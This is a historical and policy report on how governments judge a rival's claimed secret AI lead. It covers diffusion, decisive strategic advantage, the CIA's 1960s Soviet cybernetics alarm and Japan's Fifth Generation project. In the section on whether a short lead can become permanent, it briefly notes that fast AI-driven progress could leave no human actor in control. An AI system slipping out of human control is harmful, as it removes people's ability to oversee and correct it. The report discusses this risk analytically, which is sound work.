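# Secret breakthroughs and the spread of AI capabilities: how governments and analysts judge a rival's lead

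## What a claim of a secret AI breakthrough says, and how to test it

A secret breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is an undisclosed technique, or one institution's undisclosed work, that supposedly puts its owner far ahead of rivals. Governments and analysts have worried about such breakthroughs since at least the early 1960s, when the US Central Intelligence Agency was watching Soviet work on cybernetics. A threat assessment is an official or expert judgement of what a rival can do now or will be able to do by some date. Officials may respond to one by changing a research budget, restricting publication or blocking a shipment of chips. Some of the alarms were false, but in other cases the lead was real or the assessors had underestimated a rival.

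In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. Diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run a system from its first developer to others, regardless of how many people use it. The lag is the time a rival takes to match a level of capability after the first developer reaches it. Most claims of a secret breakthrough are essentially claims that the lag is long and will stay long.

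### What goes into an AI system, and how it spreads

AI developers draw on compute, data, algorithmic insight and the people who make these work together. Compute is processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, and a developer needs it both to train a model and to run it. Data is the text, code, images or recorded behaviour from which the model learns. Algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that yields a better model from the same compute and data. A method that halves the compute needed for a result is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Much of what the people know is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that passes between colleagues on the job and is hard to write down.

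Methods, chips, data and tacit knowledge spread at very different speeds. A method may fit in a few pages, so a competent rival who reads the paper or hears the idea can start trying it at once. Chips are physical, so a rival has to buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture them. Anyone can collect data from the public web, but a rival can get a company's private records only if someone hands them over or takes them. Tacit knowledge spreads mostly when the people who have it change jobs.

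A rival can also copy or imitate a finished model instead of developing one from scratch. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model, given enough hardware. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights. If they don't, a rival with ordinary paid access can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

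*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies, lists open publication, replication (a deliberate attempt to build an equivalent system), theft and leaks among the channels through which AI capabilities spread. Secrecy can also fail without any transfer, because two groups that have read the same earlier work may arrive at the same idea separately. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), distinguishes social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics. A sufficiently clever outsider can discover a technological secret without stealing anything. The paper's example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence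 agency, discovered it and kept it secret for years, but academics then described it in the open literature.

### Three claims that sound alike

"They have something we don't know about" can mean that a rival has a hidden technique, a uniquely capable institution, or a hidden stock of inputs such as chips. People switch between these meanings, often within one speech, which is seriously misleading because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

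The natural evidence for a hidden technique is a result that known methods could not produce with the compute the rival is thought to have. Because a technique is an idea, it is also the most fragile kind of advantage, and a single paper, a departing employee or an independent discovery can end it.

A uniquely capable institution is a laboratory or national programme that will keep producing advances others cannot match. One impressive result, a large budget or an ambitious plan does not establish that, since budgets and plans show what someone intends to do. A run of firsts over several years would be better evidence. The institution's advantage should also survive the loss of any one idea, because so much of it is tacit knowledge held by its staff. A rival would have to hire those people away or spend years training its own.

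A rival with a hidden stock of inputs may simply be using well-known methods with more hardware than anyone else has counted. The evidence for this is physical and at least partly countable, such as shipments, buildings and electricity use. The advantage does not leak the way an idea does, though others can build or buy their own hardware.

A surprisingly good model from a rival fits all three explanations, but each calls for a different remedy. Secrecy rules don't address a stockpile of chips, and export controls on chips can't contain an idea that has already spread.

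### When a lead would be decisive

Being ahead is common. The stronger claim is that a lead is large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Any of the three claims implies this only if the advantage is large, others neither find nor copy it, and it lasts long enough for the holder to use it.

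*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses numbered capability levels to discuss how large a lead one side would need to dominate another. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans across all cognitive domains. Advocates of racing seem to picture some level N at which AI dominates everything below it, including level N−1. But perhaps no single step gives that much advantage, and level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. A small lead gives a small advantage if capability grows smoothly, but it might be enough to dominate if capability grows in jumps. Pruet and colleagues treat which kind of growth to expect as an open technical question.

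A country may be far more powerful than its rival and still be unable to dominate it. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger by every measure but failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He also separates the claim that AI could in principle give a decisive advantage from the claim that a particular country can get one soon enough to justify the effort. People routinely use arguments for the first claim as though they also showed how soon it could happen.

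Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect followers to keep up. Returns to extra compute and data may diminish, which makes pushing the frontier harder than catching up to it. Distillation also helps followers. And AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level means holding off the best-resourced state attackers. A state that steals a model's weights catches up immediately, provided it has the skill to run and improve the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that these reasons are not conclusive, because AI might help companies defend their systems.

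The condition people most often leave out is that the lead must last long enough to be turned into military or industrial power. That could take years if military strength still depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and if robotics progresses slowly. A rival who sees what is coming may also use those years for sabotage or a military strike. So a lead of many months could be decisive if AI gains turn into power within weeks, and nearly useless if they take a decade. The length of the current lead is disputed.

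### The argument that a short lead can become permanent

A serious counterargument is that past leads eroded because they came from human research, which everyone could do at about the same speed, and that this will change once AI does the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that the ability of AI systems would then set the pace of progress, so whoever crosses that threshold first, even by a little, would pull away as long as their lead grew faster than imitation shrank it.

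The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design a better one. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), this happens only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. A growing share of a laboratory's work being done by AI is not enough to show a sustained loop.

Sytsma (2026) develops the argument most fully in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy widens its initial lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The term refers to resources and does not imply conquest. Sytsma models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Diffusion tends to close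 the quality gap, but the gap can widen again if AI speeds up AI research or the leader reinvests what it earns and learns.

The reinvestment route needs no self-improving AI, which makes it the more surprising of the two. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and $\rho$ is how strongly better technology widens use. The two $\lambda$ terms are the rates at which the quality gap ($x$) and the deployment gap ($z$) would change if left alone. Both are negative when the gaps are closing, so their product is positive. Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year. The right-hand side is then 0.04, and the lead widens if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both above 0.2. Such values are not far-fetched, but nobody has measured either number for AGI, so Sytsma lets both range from 0 to 1. When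 hardware is scarce, income can create a similar loop, in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware, and learns from running more AI on it.

The follower caught up in about a fifth of the 4,000 simulated runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs involved AI progress speeding up further AI progress. The initial head start, which ranged from 3 to 24 months, mainly affected how extreme the gap became and had little effect on how often the follower caught up.

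These shares depend on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$ and should not be read as odds. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive, and a positive value almost guarantees divergence in this model. The top of the range assumes that automated research speeds up software progress fourfold, that half of software progress counts towards quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after diffusion and imitation. The quarter was assumed for simplicity, and it is the number that the history of diffusion bears on most directly. If rivals copy nearly everything, the leader's share falls towards zero, and so does the top of the range.

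Two further objections apply even if the mathematics is right. First, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that someone must hold a decisive advantage, and that very fast, AI-driven progress makes it more likely that no human actor stays in control of the result. Sytsma's model leaves out that possibility. Second, feedback does not necessarily favour secretive developers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares closed laboratories, which have strong internal loops but exchange little, with an open ecosystem in which amplification comes from improvements spreading between developers. Its parameters are illustrative, so it cannot settle which wins, but it shows that "AI improves AI" and "the leader keeps the gains" are separate assumptions.

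Most of the historical record comes from before AI could do much AI research. Analysts can use it to estimate how quickly rivals used to catch up, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI self-improvement would extend a lead faster than rivals could close it.

### Testing a claim, and the cases nobody hears about

The test for each case has four parts. The first is a dated claim, stating who said what about which rival and by when it was supposed to come true. The second is the evidence the claimant had at the time, excluding anything that emerged later. The third is the outcome, including when others reached the same capability, if they did. The fourth is the error and its direction, because an assessor can rate a rival too high or too low, and checking only for false alarms would miss the cases where sceptics were wrong.

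Sometimes a claim comes with no evidence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The claims could still be true, but the report gave readers no way to check them.

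Forecasting research has a stricter version of this test. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes tournaments that the US intelligence community commissioned between 2011 and 2015, in which five university groups predicted hundreds of events. The organisers used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Warnings about a rival's secret AI seldom include a probability, so one can usually work out only the direction and rough size of the error.

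Nine chosen cases cannot show how often such warnings are wrong. Even if eight of the nine had proved false, it would not follow that the next had an eight-in-nine chance of being false. False alarms are memorable and leave behind budgets, speeches and embarrassed officials, while a secret that held leaves nothing to study. Before GCHQ's work became public, anyone listing the secret breakthroughs in cryptography would have left out one of the most important without knowing it. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will make discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside, which would widen this gap in the record. A correct warning can also look false in hindsight if it prompted a successful effort to catch up.

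Measuring an error rate requires a large set of forecasts, collected without regard to how they turned out. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 such forecasts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reported that the forecasts came from two teams in a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were very good at separating what would happen from what would not, and at matching their stated confidence to how often they were right. In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and could quantify 2,013 of them. Those were also well calibrated, and where confidence and accuracy differed, the analysts were underconfident.

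That is some reason not to assume that intelligence analysts naturally exaggerate, though forecasting politics is different from judging a rival's unpublished research. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they do not know how often they are wrong or in which direction.

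## Soviet cybernetics and the CIA, 1961–1966

In the early 1960s, several officials in Washington believed that the Soviet Union would soon run its economy by computer and that the United States had no comparable project. The CIA has since declassified some of its reports on the subject, so readers can compare what its analysts expected with what the Soviets built.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics, the science behind the alarm, in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Wiener and his colleagues thought the same mathematics could describe a living body, and perhaps a society.

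The historian Slava Gerovitch traced the Soviet history of cybernetics in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a reactionary pseudo-science. After Stalin's death reformers adopted it, and researchers used the label to protect work that his regime had suppressed. Genetics came back as "biological cybernetics". The label eventually covered computing, control engineering, mathematical economics and many other fields. Americans worked on all of these too but did not treat them as one programme, which made comparisons between the two countries hard to interpret.

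Soviet cyberneticians made their boldest promises about the economy. "Economic cyberneticians" described it as an enormous set of feedback loops, which planners could tune if they had good enough information. They proposed regional computer centres to collect and process economic data, and a national network to connect them. In October 1961, just in time for a Communist Party congress, the Cybernetics Council of the Soviet Academy of Sciences published these ideas in a book, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The new Party Programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Aksel Berg, the engineer admiral who chaired the council, wrote in 1962 that computers would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

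### From a private briefing to the president

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In August 1961, before the congress met, its senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to the natural sciences, the economy and "the shaping of society as a whole". The agency's task force on cybernetics also warned that a jump in Soviet productivity might disrupt world markets.

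John J. Ford headed the task force. On 15 October 1962 he gave an informal talk at the home of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to an audience that included Attorney General Robert Kennedy. Ford described the Soviet commitment to "a fundamentally cybernetic strategy in the construction of communism" as a serious threat. Before he finished, news arrived that the Soviets had missiles in Cuba.

Senior officials asked for the rest even as the missile crisis unfolded. On 17 October Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., President Kennedy's special assistant. He wrote that the communist bloc had a joint programme to win the East–West conflict through cybernetics, while the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy for it. Although Ford was a CIA analyst, he was writing as a private citizen, and the agency took no official position on Soviet cybernetics.

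On 20 October Schlesinger repeated the claim just as forcefully to Robert Kennedy, telling him that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 they might have whole enterprises or groups of industries under "closed-loop, feedback control employing self-teaching computers". In closed-loop control, the computer adjusts the process without human intervention. Schlesinger concluded that "we are finished" if the Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

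Schlesinger's memo comes close to claiming that cybernetics would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and it usefully gives a date. The supposed advantage would come from a national programme. Nobody claimed that the Soviets had a secret algorithm, and Soviet enthusiasts were publishing as widely as they could. Ford thought Americans had missed the scale and unity of the effort.

In November, once the missile crisis had eased, Schlesinger raised the matter with the president. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel to "take a look at what we're doing compared to what they're doing". That was a better question than the one Ford had answered, because it required examining both sides.

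### The sceptics

Wiesner had run the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and regarded Wiener as his mentor, so he had no prejudice against the field. He recruited a panel of people who knew it through different disciplines. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired the panel, and its members included the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Tukey, the computer scientist Willis Ware and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow.

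Arrow had made up his mind before Kennedy asked for the panel. In a letter of 1 November 1962, two weeks after Ford's summary, he judged that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research that American corporations were already doing between them, though not under a common name. Operations research uses mathematics to schedule, allocate and route things efficiently. He added that the Soviets had collected a vast amount of economic data which "nobody has really been able to figure out how to make good use of". A faster computer does not solve that problem, because someone still has to decide what to calculate and how to use the answer.

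Ford's case depended on the assumption that Soviet planners already knew how to run the economy and lacked only the means to do the calculations. If so, computers would have been a formidable weapon. Arrow questioned this assumption because he thought the planners lacked the knowledge as well. He doubted that even full computerisation would bring an economy "perfect stability", and he suspected that the machines might serve mainly as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

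Wiesner called the idea of a "cybernetics gap" ridiculous in the extreme, but he heard the other side. In February 1963 he received a manuscript from George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, who predicted that a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" would replace the missile gap in Western worries by about 1970. Wiesner sponsored his further research. In 1964, after leaving office, Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see for himself, and the only modern automated production plant he could find bottled champagne. Because a visitor doesn't see everything, the trip is weak evidence about closed military plants. It is better evidence about civilian industry, where Schlesinger expected the revolution.

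Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, also took part in the panel's work. He recalled in his 1991 memoirs that the CIA had sent the president a thick report about a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics, and that the panel had dismissed it as "a fairy story". If the panel had called the danger genuine, he wrote, American AI research would have had "all the funding it could possibly use for years to come".

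Simon was writing almost thirty years later, knowing how things had turned out, and his story makes the people in it look good. Still, he was right about the incentive. Experts on a rival's technology usually work on the same technology, and a frightening assessment is good for their budgets. The panel's scepticism went against its members' interests, so it deserves somewhat more weight than an alarm from the same people would have.

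The panel met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study. The CIA's analysts continued their work, and in February 1964 they sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government, including some at the Defense Department, the State Department and the National Security Agency.

### The 1964 report on Soviet AI

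A second report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, followed in September 1964. In it, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence concluded that Soviet research was "now about as advanced as US work" and would probably go on advancing at least as fast as research in the West. The Office also thought significant theoretical achievements within five years "highly probable", but it didn't say what would count as significant, so the forecast can't be checked.

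The evidence came mainly from open Soviet literature available by 1 May 1964. This was a good basis for judging theory, because papers contain the methods and often the results. Some of the work was impressive. Mark Ayzerman, at a Moscow institute for automation, was teaching a machine to read handwritten digits without telling it in advance what to look for. He treated each image as a point in a space with many dimensions, and started from a colleague's hypothesis that images of the same digit would be close together in that space.

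Ayzerman tried two methods. In the first, the machine drew dividing planes at random and kept only the pieces that separated examples of different digits. In the second, each training example raised a hill around its own point, and the machine gave a new image the label of the digit whose hill was highest at the image's point. After ten examples of each digit, the second method read five digits without error and all ten with 85 per cent accuracy.

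The CIA's analysts noted that an American device for identifying sonar contacts used a method very like Ayzerman's second one. This gave them good reason to judge the two countries level in pattern recognition. But the American device was about to enter service, while Ayzerman's work was an experiment with digits. The analysts were comparing ideas, and one country can be well ahead in using ideas that both have.

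The CIA estimated that as of 1961 the Soviets were two to three years behind in self-organising systems, meaning machines that develop new programs for their own operation, but the evidence was less complete than that conclusion suggests. Its analysts had compared papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev with papers from a 1959 American conference, and found similar topics and a similar level of achievement. This is a sensible way to measure a lag, but they also reported that the Soviets had apparently left a significant part of this work unpublished. In several cases Western readers knew only the title of a conference paper.

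In the middle of the text, the analysts admitted that AI research had split into rival schools and that they had no standard criteria for comparing them. An American expert who found no Soviet work on his favourite approach would rate the Soviets lower, while his opponents would say that the Soviets had sensibly avoided a dead end. Setting the schools aside and looking at shared problems, the analysts concluded that the two countries were roughly even. That may have been right, but it was a judgement, and anyone who read only the numbered conclusions would have taken it for a measurement.

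The forecast about speed has a different weakness, which is that fast progress while catching up is poor evidence of how fast a country will go once it has to make its own discoveries. The CIA attributed the apparently faster Soviet progress to official support, and noted in the same passage that the Soviets had started late. A late starter can move quickly because others have already published what works. One of the Soviet projects in the report was a perceptron, a simple learning machine that American researchers had developed first.

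Soviet scientists debated in print, with unusual freedom, whether a machine could think. In June 1962, about a thousand specialists attended a Moscow conference on the philosophy of cybernetics, where the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued that materialists had no well-founded objection to a thinking machine. The CIA took the freedom of this debate as proof of how much importance the regime attached to AI.

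The analysts had some reason to treat open debate as a sign of state commitment. The Soviet press had been denouncing cybernetics ten years earlier, and scientists could hardly have argued so openly without official protection. But a government can permit debate without spending much. Permission shows approval, whereas the CIA needed evidence of money, factories and orders for machines. A state that expected a technology to decide the Cold War might also have kept its best work secret. If open debate shows commitment, and unpublished papers also hint at something important, it is hard to say what evidence would have lowered the analysts' estimate.

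The CIA's most consequential conclusion was that, once theories became designs, Soviet engineers "probably will be able to produce the equipment". The analysts offered little support for this because they had left conventional digital computing, the Soviet programme's weakest area, outside the scope of their study.

### A national network with 350 possible nodes

The planned computer network worried the CIA more than any single piece of research. According to Baltic Worlds, the CIA reported in 1964 that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the network's Moscow centre "on a site already selected". A January 1965 report warned that smaller "satellite" centres would be interconnected region by region by 1967.

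The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963, was supposed to develop the system, but its staff worked in a few crowded rooms without a computer. Their first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B with a small memory, arrived in 1967, and the institute had to install it in a local high school. To run a few experimental simulations, the staff linked it to a better machine at their Leningrad branch, forming the institute's first network. The institute's own building was not ready until the mid-1970s.

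The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) put the number of computer centres that might one day join the network at 350, up from 240 a year earlier. A footnote describes the 110 additional centres as "built or identified during 1965", so some of them may have existed earlier without the analysts knowing. The centres rarely had more than one machine, and none was linked to any network. Computers were scarce, with only nine in all of Lithuania in 1968, and organisations that had managed to get one did not want to share it.

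Gerovitch cites the 1966 report as part of the CIA's wild overestimate, which is fair for the headline number but a little harsh on the rest. In the summary, the CIA stated that the Soviets were "still at an early stage" with the network, but later in the same text it described the network as "under construction". Both phrases could describe a project with some research and a few plans behind it, but they give very different impressions, and a busy official might have remembered either.

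The 1966 report also contains evidence against Schlesinger's forecast. American scientists who attended a Soviet conference on automatic control, which opened in Odessa in September 1965, got the impression that most Soviet computer control was still at the planning stage. The computers already in use processed and displayed data to help human operators. They did not provide the closed-loop control that Schlesinger had feared would spread across whole industries by 1970.

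The analysts had become more realistic about Soviet hardware since 1964. They praised the BESM-6, a new Soviet computer capable of up to a million operations a second, but noted that its input and output units only matched equipment that had been available to Americans for six years. Making such machines widely available would take years more. The CIA blamed Soviet weaknesses in computing on poor production technology and thought the scientific know-how was sound. That diagnosis holds up well. A census in January 1970 found about 5,500 computers in the Soviet Union, against 62,500 in the United States.

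Ideas had meanwhile crossed the Iron Curtain easily. An American review of Soviet work on the logical design of circuits, which the CIA summarised, found that Soviet authors knew the foreign literature very well and often picked it up surprisingly fast. They lagged behind the United States overall but led on a few specialised problems, perhaps because they could leave the rest to foreigners and read the results. Soviet publishers also published articles on the design of IBM's latest computers. But the ability to produce computers in quantity did not spread, because Soviet factories could not gain it by reading about the machines.

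The analysts' basic mistake about the network was to treat plans as capability, as some present-day views of China also do. A site for a building was evidence of what someone hoped to do, and so were Soviet announcements about computers for factories, such as the one in March 1965 that 119 plants would get them within two years. To estimate what the Soviets could do, the CIA needed to know how many machines were working, what they were doing and whether they were connected. Some of this was hard to find out in a closed country, but the analysts could have labelled each item as planned, under test or in operation. Where they did so, as with the report from the steamship, they were much closer to the truth.

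They also mistook the enthusiasts' views for government policy. The mistake was easier to make than it looks now, because the enthusiasts included an admiral and the Party Programme had endorsed their science. But the endorsement did not commit any ministry to giving up power or money. Computerised planning threatened officials whose authority came from making the decisions themselves, and they slowed the reform with repeated reviews and reorganisations until it stopped. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) examines how proposals for a national network were debated and revised in the 1960s and 1970s. The enthusiasts kept writing throughout, so an analyst who followed their publications would have thought the programme was thriving.

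The endorsement had little practical effect. In the mid-1960s the cybernetic economists asked the Ministry of Defence, which was building its own computer network, to open it to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got as much money for technology as it asked for while the economists got nothing, and that if the two cooperated neither would get any. The CIA thus had reason to look for a Soviet computer network, since the Soviets were willing to pay for a military one, but they would not pay for the one that was supposed to transform the economy. According to Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, no Soviet attempt to build a nationwide network succeeded between 1959 and 1989.

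Even so, the scare outlasted the evidence for it. Ford told a conference at Georgetown University in November 1964 that information techniques in government might become a new field of international competition over the next 15 years. In 1967, while the economists in Moscow were setting up their Ural computer in the high school, a senior Air Force intelligence officer who took up the theme warned that a command centre in Moscow might one day impose a "cybernated" system on the United States.

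### Whether the scare paid for American AI

Simon joked that honesty had cost American AI a fortune, but from 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the field generously through its Information Processing Techniques Office. Much of the money went to Project MAC at MIT. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research there, remembered having more than he could spend. For several years he never had to choose between two projects, because he could fund both.

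The timing suggests a link between the alarm, which reached the president in November 1962, and the grants, which began the next year. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the ARPA office, very likely heard about Ford's warnings. He was close to Wiesner, divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's White House staff, and had worked with Rosenblith and Miller at MIT before they joined the cybernetics panel. Gerovitch argues in Baltic Worlds that the scare drew the attention of American science administrators to the interaction of people and machines.

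But Licklider was already interested in the subject. He had attended Wiener's weekly discussions in Cambridge after the war, and in 1960, two years before Ford's briefing, he published a plan for a network of "thinking centers" in which many people would share computers. He later recalled telling Pentagon officials that command and control required officers to work with a computer directly, and that the usual practice of handing over a batch of work and waiting for the results was ridiculous for that purpose. This argument did not depend on Soviet interest in cybernetics.

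Wiesner and the panel, who were best placed to pass on the alarm, had also rejected it. If Licklider learned about Soviet cybernetics from them, he learned that they thought little of the threat. The money also did not go to cybernetics, the field that Ford wanted to promote. The scare associated cybernetics with communism, which according to Gerovitch hindered federal funding for it. Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cybernetician, recalled that officials had wanted "to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could".

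Wiener's ideas clearly influenced ARPA, through Licklider, but it is much less clear that fear of the Soviets did. The scare may have made a few officials more willing to approve the grants, and the dates alone can't rule that out. A budget request or memo from 1962 or 1963 that used Soviet cybernetics to justify the grants would be better evidence, but Gerovitch's account, which draws heavily on the Kennedy archives, does not cite one.

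## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981–1992

In September 1982, twenty years after Ford's briefing, Robert Kahn of DARPA proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million on advanced computing over six years. He gave competition with Japan as the reason. Kahn ran the office that Licklider had once run, when the agency was called ARPA. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces how the proposal became a programme costing about $1 billion.

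The rival was a ten-year project that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had announced in October 1981 to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers, which were supposed to think. The first generation had run on vacuum tubes, the second on transistors and the third on integrated circuits. The fourth used processors that fit on a single chip, which engineers could make by the late 1970s.

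Japan ran the Fifth Generation project openly, and nobody accused it of hiding anything. MITI announced the project at an international conference after its planners had consulted foreign experts, and the researchers published their results. Because secrecy played no part, the case tests two other beliefs: that one technique would transform computing and that one institution could deliver it.

### Facts, rules and many processors

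A conventional program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the technique MITI chose, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine derives answers from them. Three lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, show the idea:

```
parent(akiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts, which state that Akiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's. The third is a rule, which makes X a grandparent of Z if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. If someone asks for Akiko's grandchildren, the machine runs a search that the programmer didn't have to write. It looks for a child of Akiko, finds Ben, looks for a child of Ben and returns "Chie".

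Logic programming seemed to suit parallel machines, which divide a job among many processors. If Akiko had five children, five processors could search at the same time, each looking for the children of one of them. Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, who invented logic programming with Alain Colmerauer of Marseille, made this case in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, written during the project. The engineers measured speed in logical inferences, which are roughly steps like those in the example. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, gave their targets as 30,000 a second on an early machine that took one step at a time, and eventually a billion a second on a parallel one.

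Faster inference helps only with knowledge that somebody has written down. A machine that makes a billion inferences a second can't conclude that Akiko is older than her child Ben unless it has a rule that parents are older than their children. People have an enormous amount of such common-sense knowledge, and nobody knew how to put it all into a program.

Gaines also complained that the press was confusing the Fifth Generation with a separate MITI project, which aimed to build very fast machines for scientific arithmetic. Clifford confused the two in *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, where he listed supercomputers among the Fifth Generation's goals. Faster arithmetic was a much more predictable aim than machine intelligence, and it threatened American companies that already sold such machines, so the confusion made the Fifth Generation look less speculative than it was.

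### The argument for alarm, and a review of it

Edward Feigenbaum led one of the groups that had pioneered expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist such as a doctor or a chemist by applying rules taken from human experts. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, the book that did most to spread alarm about the Japanese project. According to Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, they argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a nation's wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had no choice but to dominate the knowledge industry. They therefore saw the Fifth Generation as Japan's bid to become the world's leading industrial power, and warned that if it succeeded the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They concluded that America needed a large,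 concentrated project of its own, for its defence as well as its prosperity.

A shortage of raw materials may explain why Japan wanted to lead in computing, but it isn't evidence that Japan could. For that, people pointed to MITI's record, which did give real grounds for alarm. Clifford reports that 15 American companies had made one generation of memory chip but only three made the next in significant volume, and that those three lost a combined $46.5 million on it in 1982. Kahn argued from the same precedent that Japan, having overtaken the United States in memory chips in about a decade, might do the same in AI. But memory chips were a known product that Japanese companies had learned to make better and more cheaply, whereas nobody had yet built a thinking machine that they could improve.

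The AI pioneer John McCarthy visited the project's institute, ICOT, and examined its work in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from Japanese computer companies for three years each. They were using logic programming, imported from France and Britain, and an MIT scheme for organising parallel machines. Some Japanese university scientists thought the project looked to the West too much.

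McCarthy expected the parallel machines to work, since building them was straightforward engineering. He was less confident about the larger goals, which depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited, he asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, his own field, and was told "no-one".

Specialists naturally think their own speciality essential, and McCarthy's alternative to a big national plan, more money for researchers' own proposals, would have suited people like him. He also saw the project when it was small. By 1991 the institute had 90 members, and about 500 people at subcontracted companies also worked on the project. But the whole forecast depended on the answer to his factual question, and any other visitor could have asked it.

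Garvey reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, another AI scientist, objected in his own review that Simon and Allen Newell had claimed in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create. By their account, Japan's goals for the 1990s had been nearly met for 25 years.

### How Japan got into the American budget

Kahn wanted more money for computing research well before he could cite Japan's project as a reason. He took over his office in 1979 on the condition that its budget would grow. He believed that microelectronics, parallel computers and AI were all on the verge of major advances, and that the cuts of the 1970s had left the universities working on them short of money. He took the idea of a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in autumn 1981. Roland and Shiman treat it as a coincidence that the Japanese were unveiling their own programme at the same time.

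Successive drafts of the plan show that the research was only loosely tied to a particular rival. In September 1982 Kahn wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on "generic AI based technology". In May 1983 he produced a new version with more military content, in which the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat. Its first phase would cost $689 million, well within the range he had asked for when the rival was Japan. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense".

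In Congress, where Feigenbaum testified, Japan remained the best argument for DARPA's programme. Computer scientists had nicknamed him "chicken little", after the character who thinks the sky is falling, but legislators took him seriously. In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Congress approved the programme that December.

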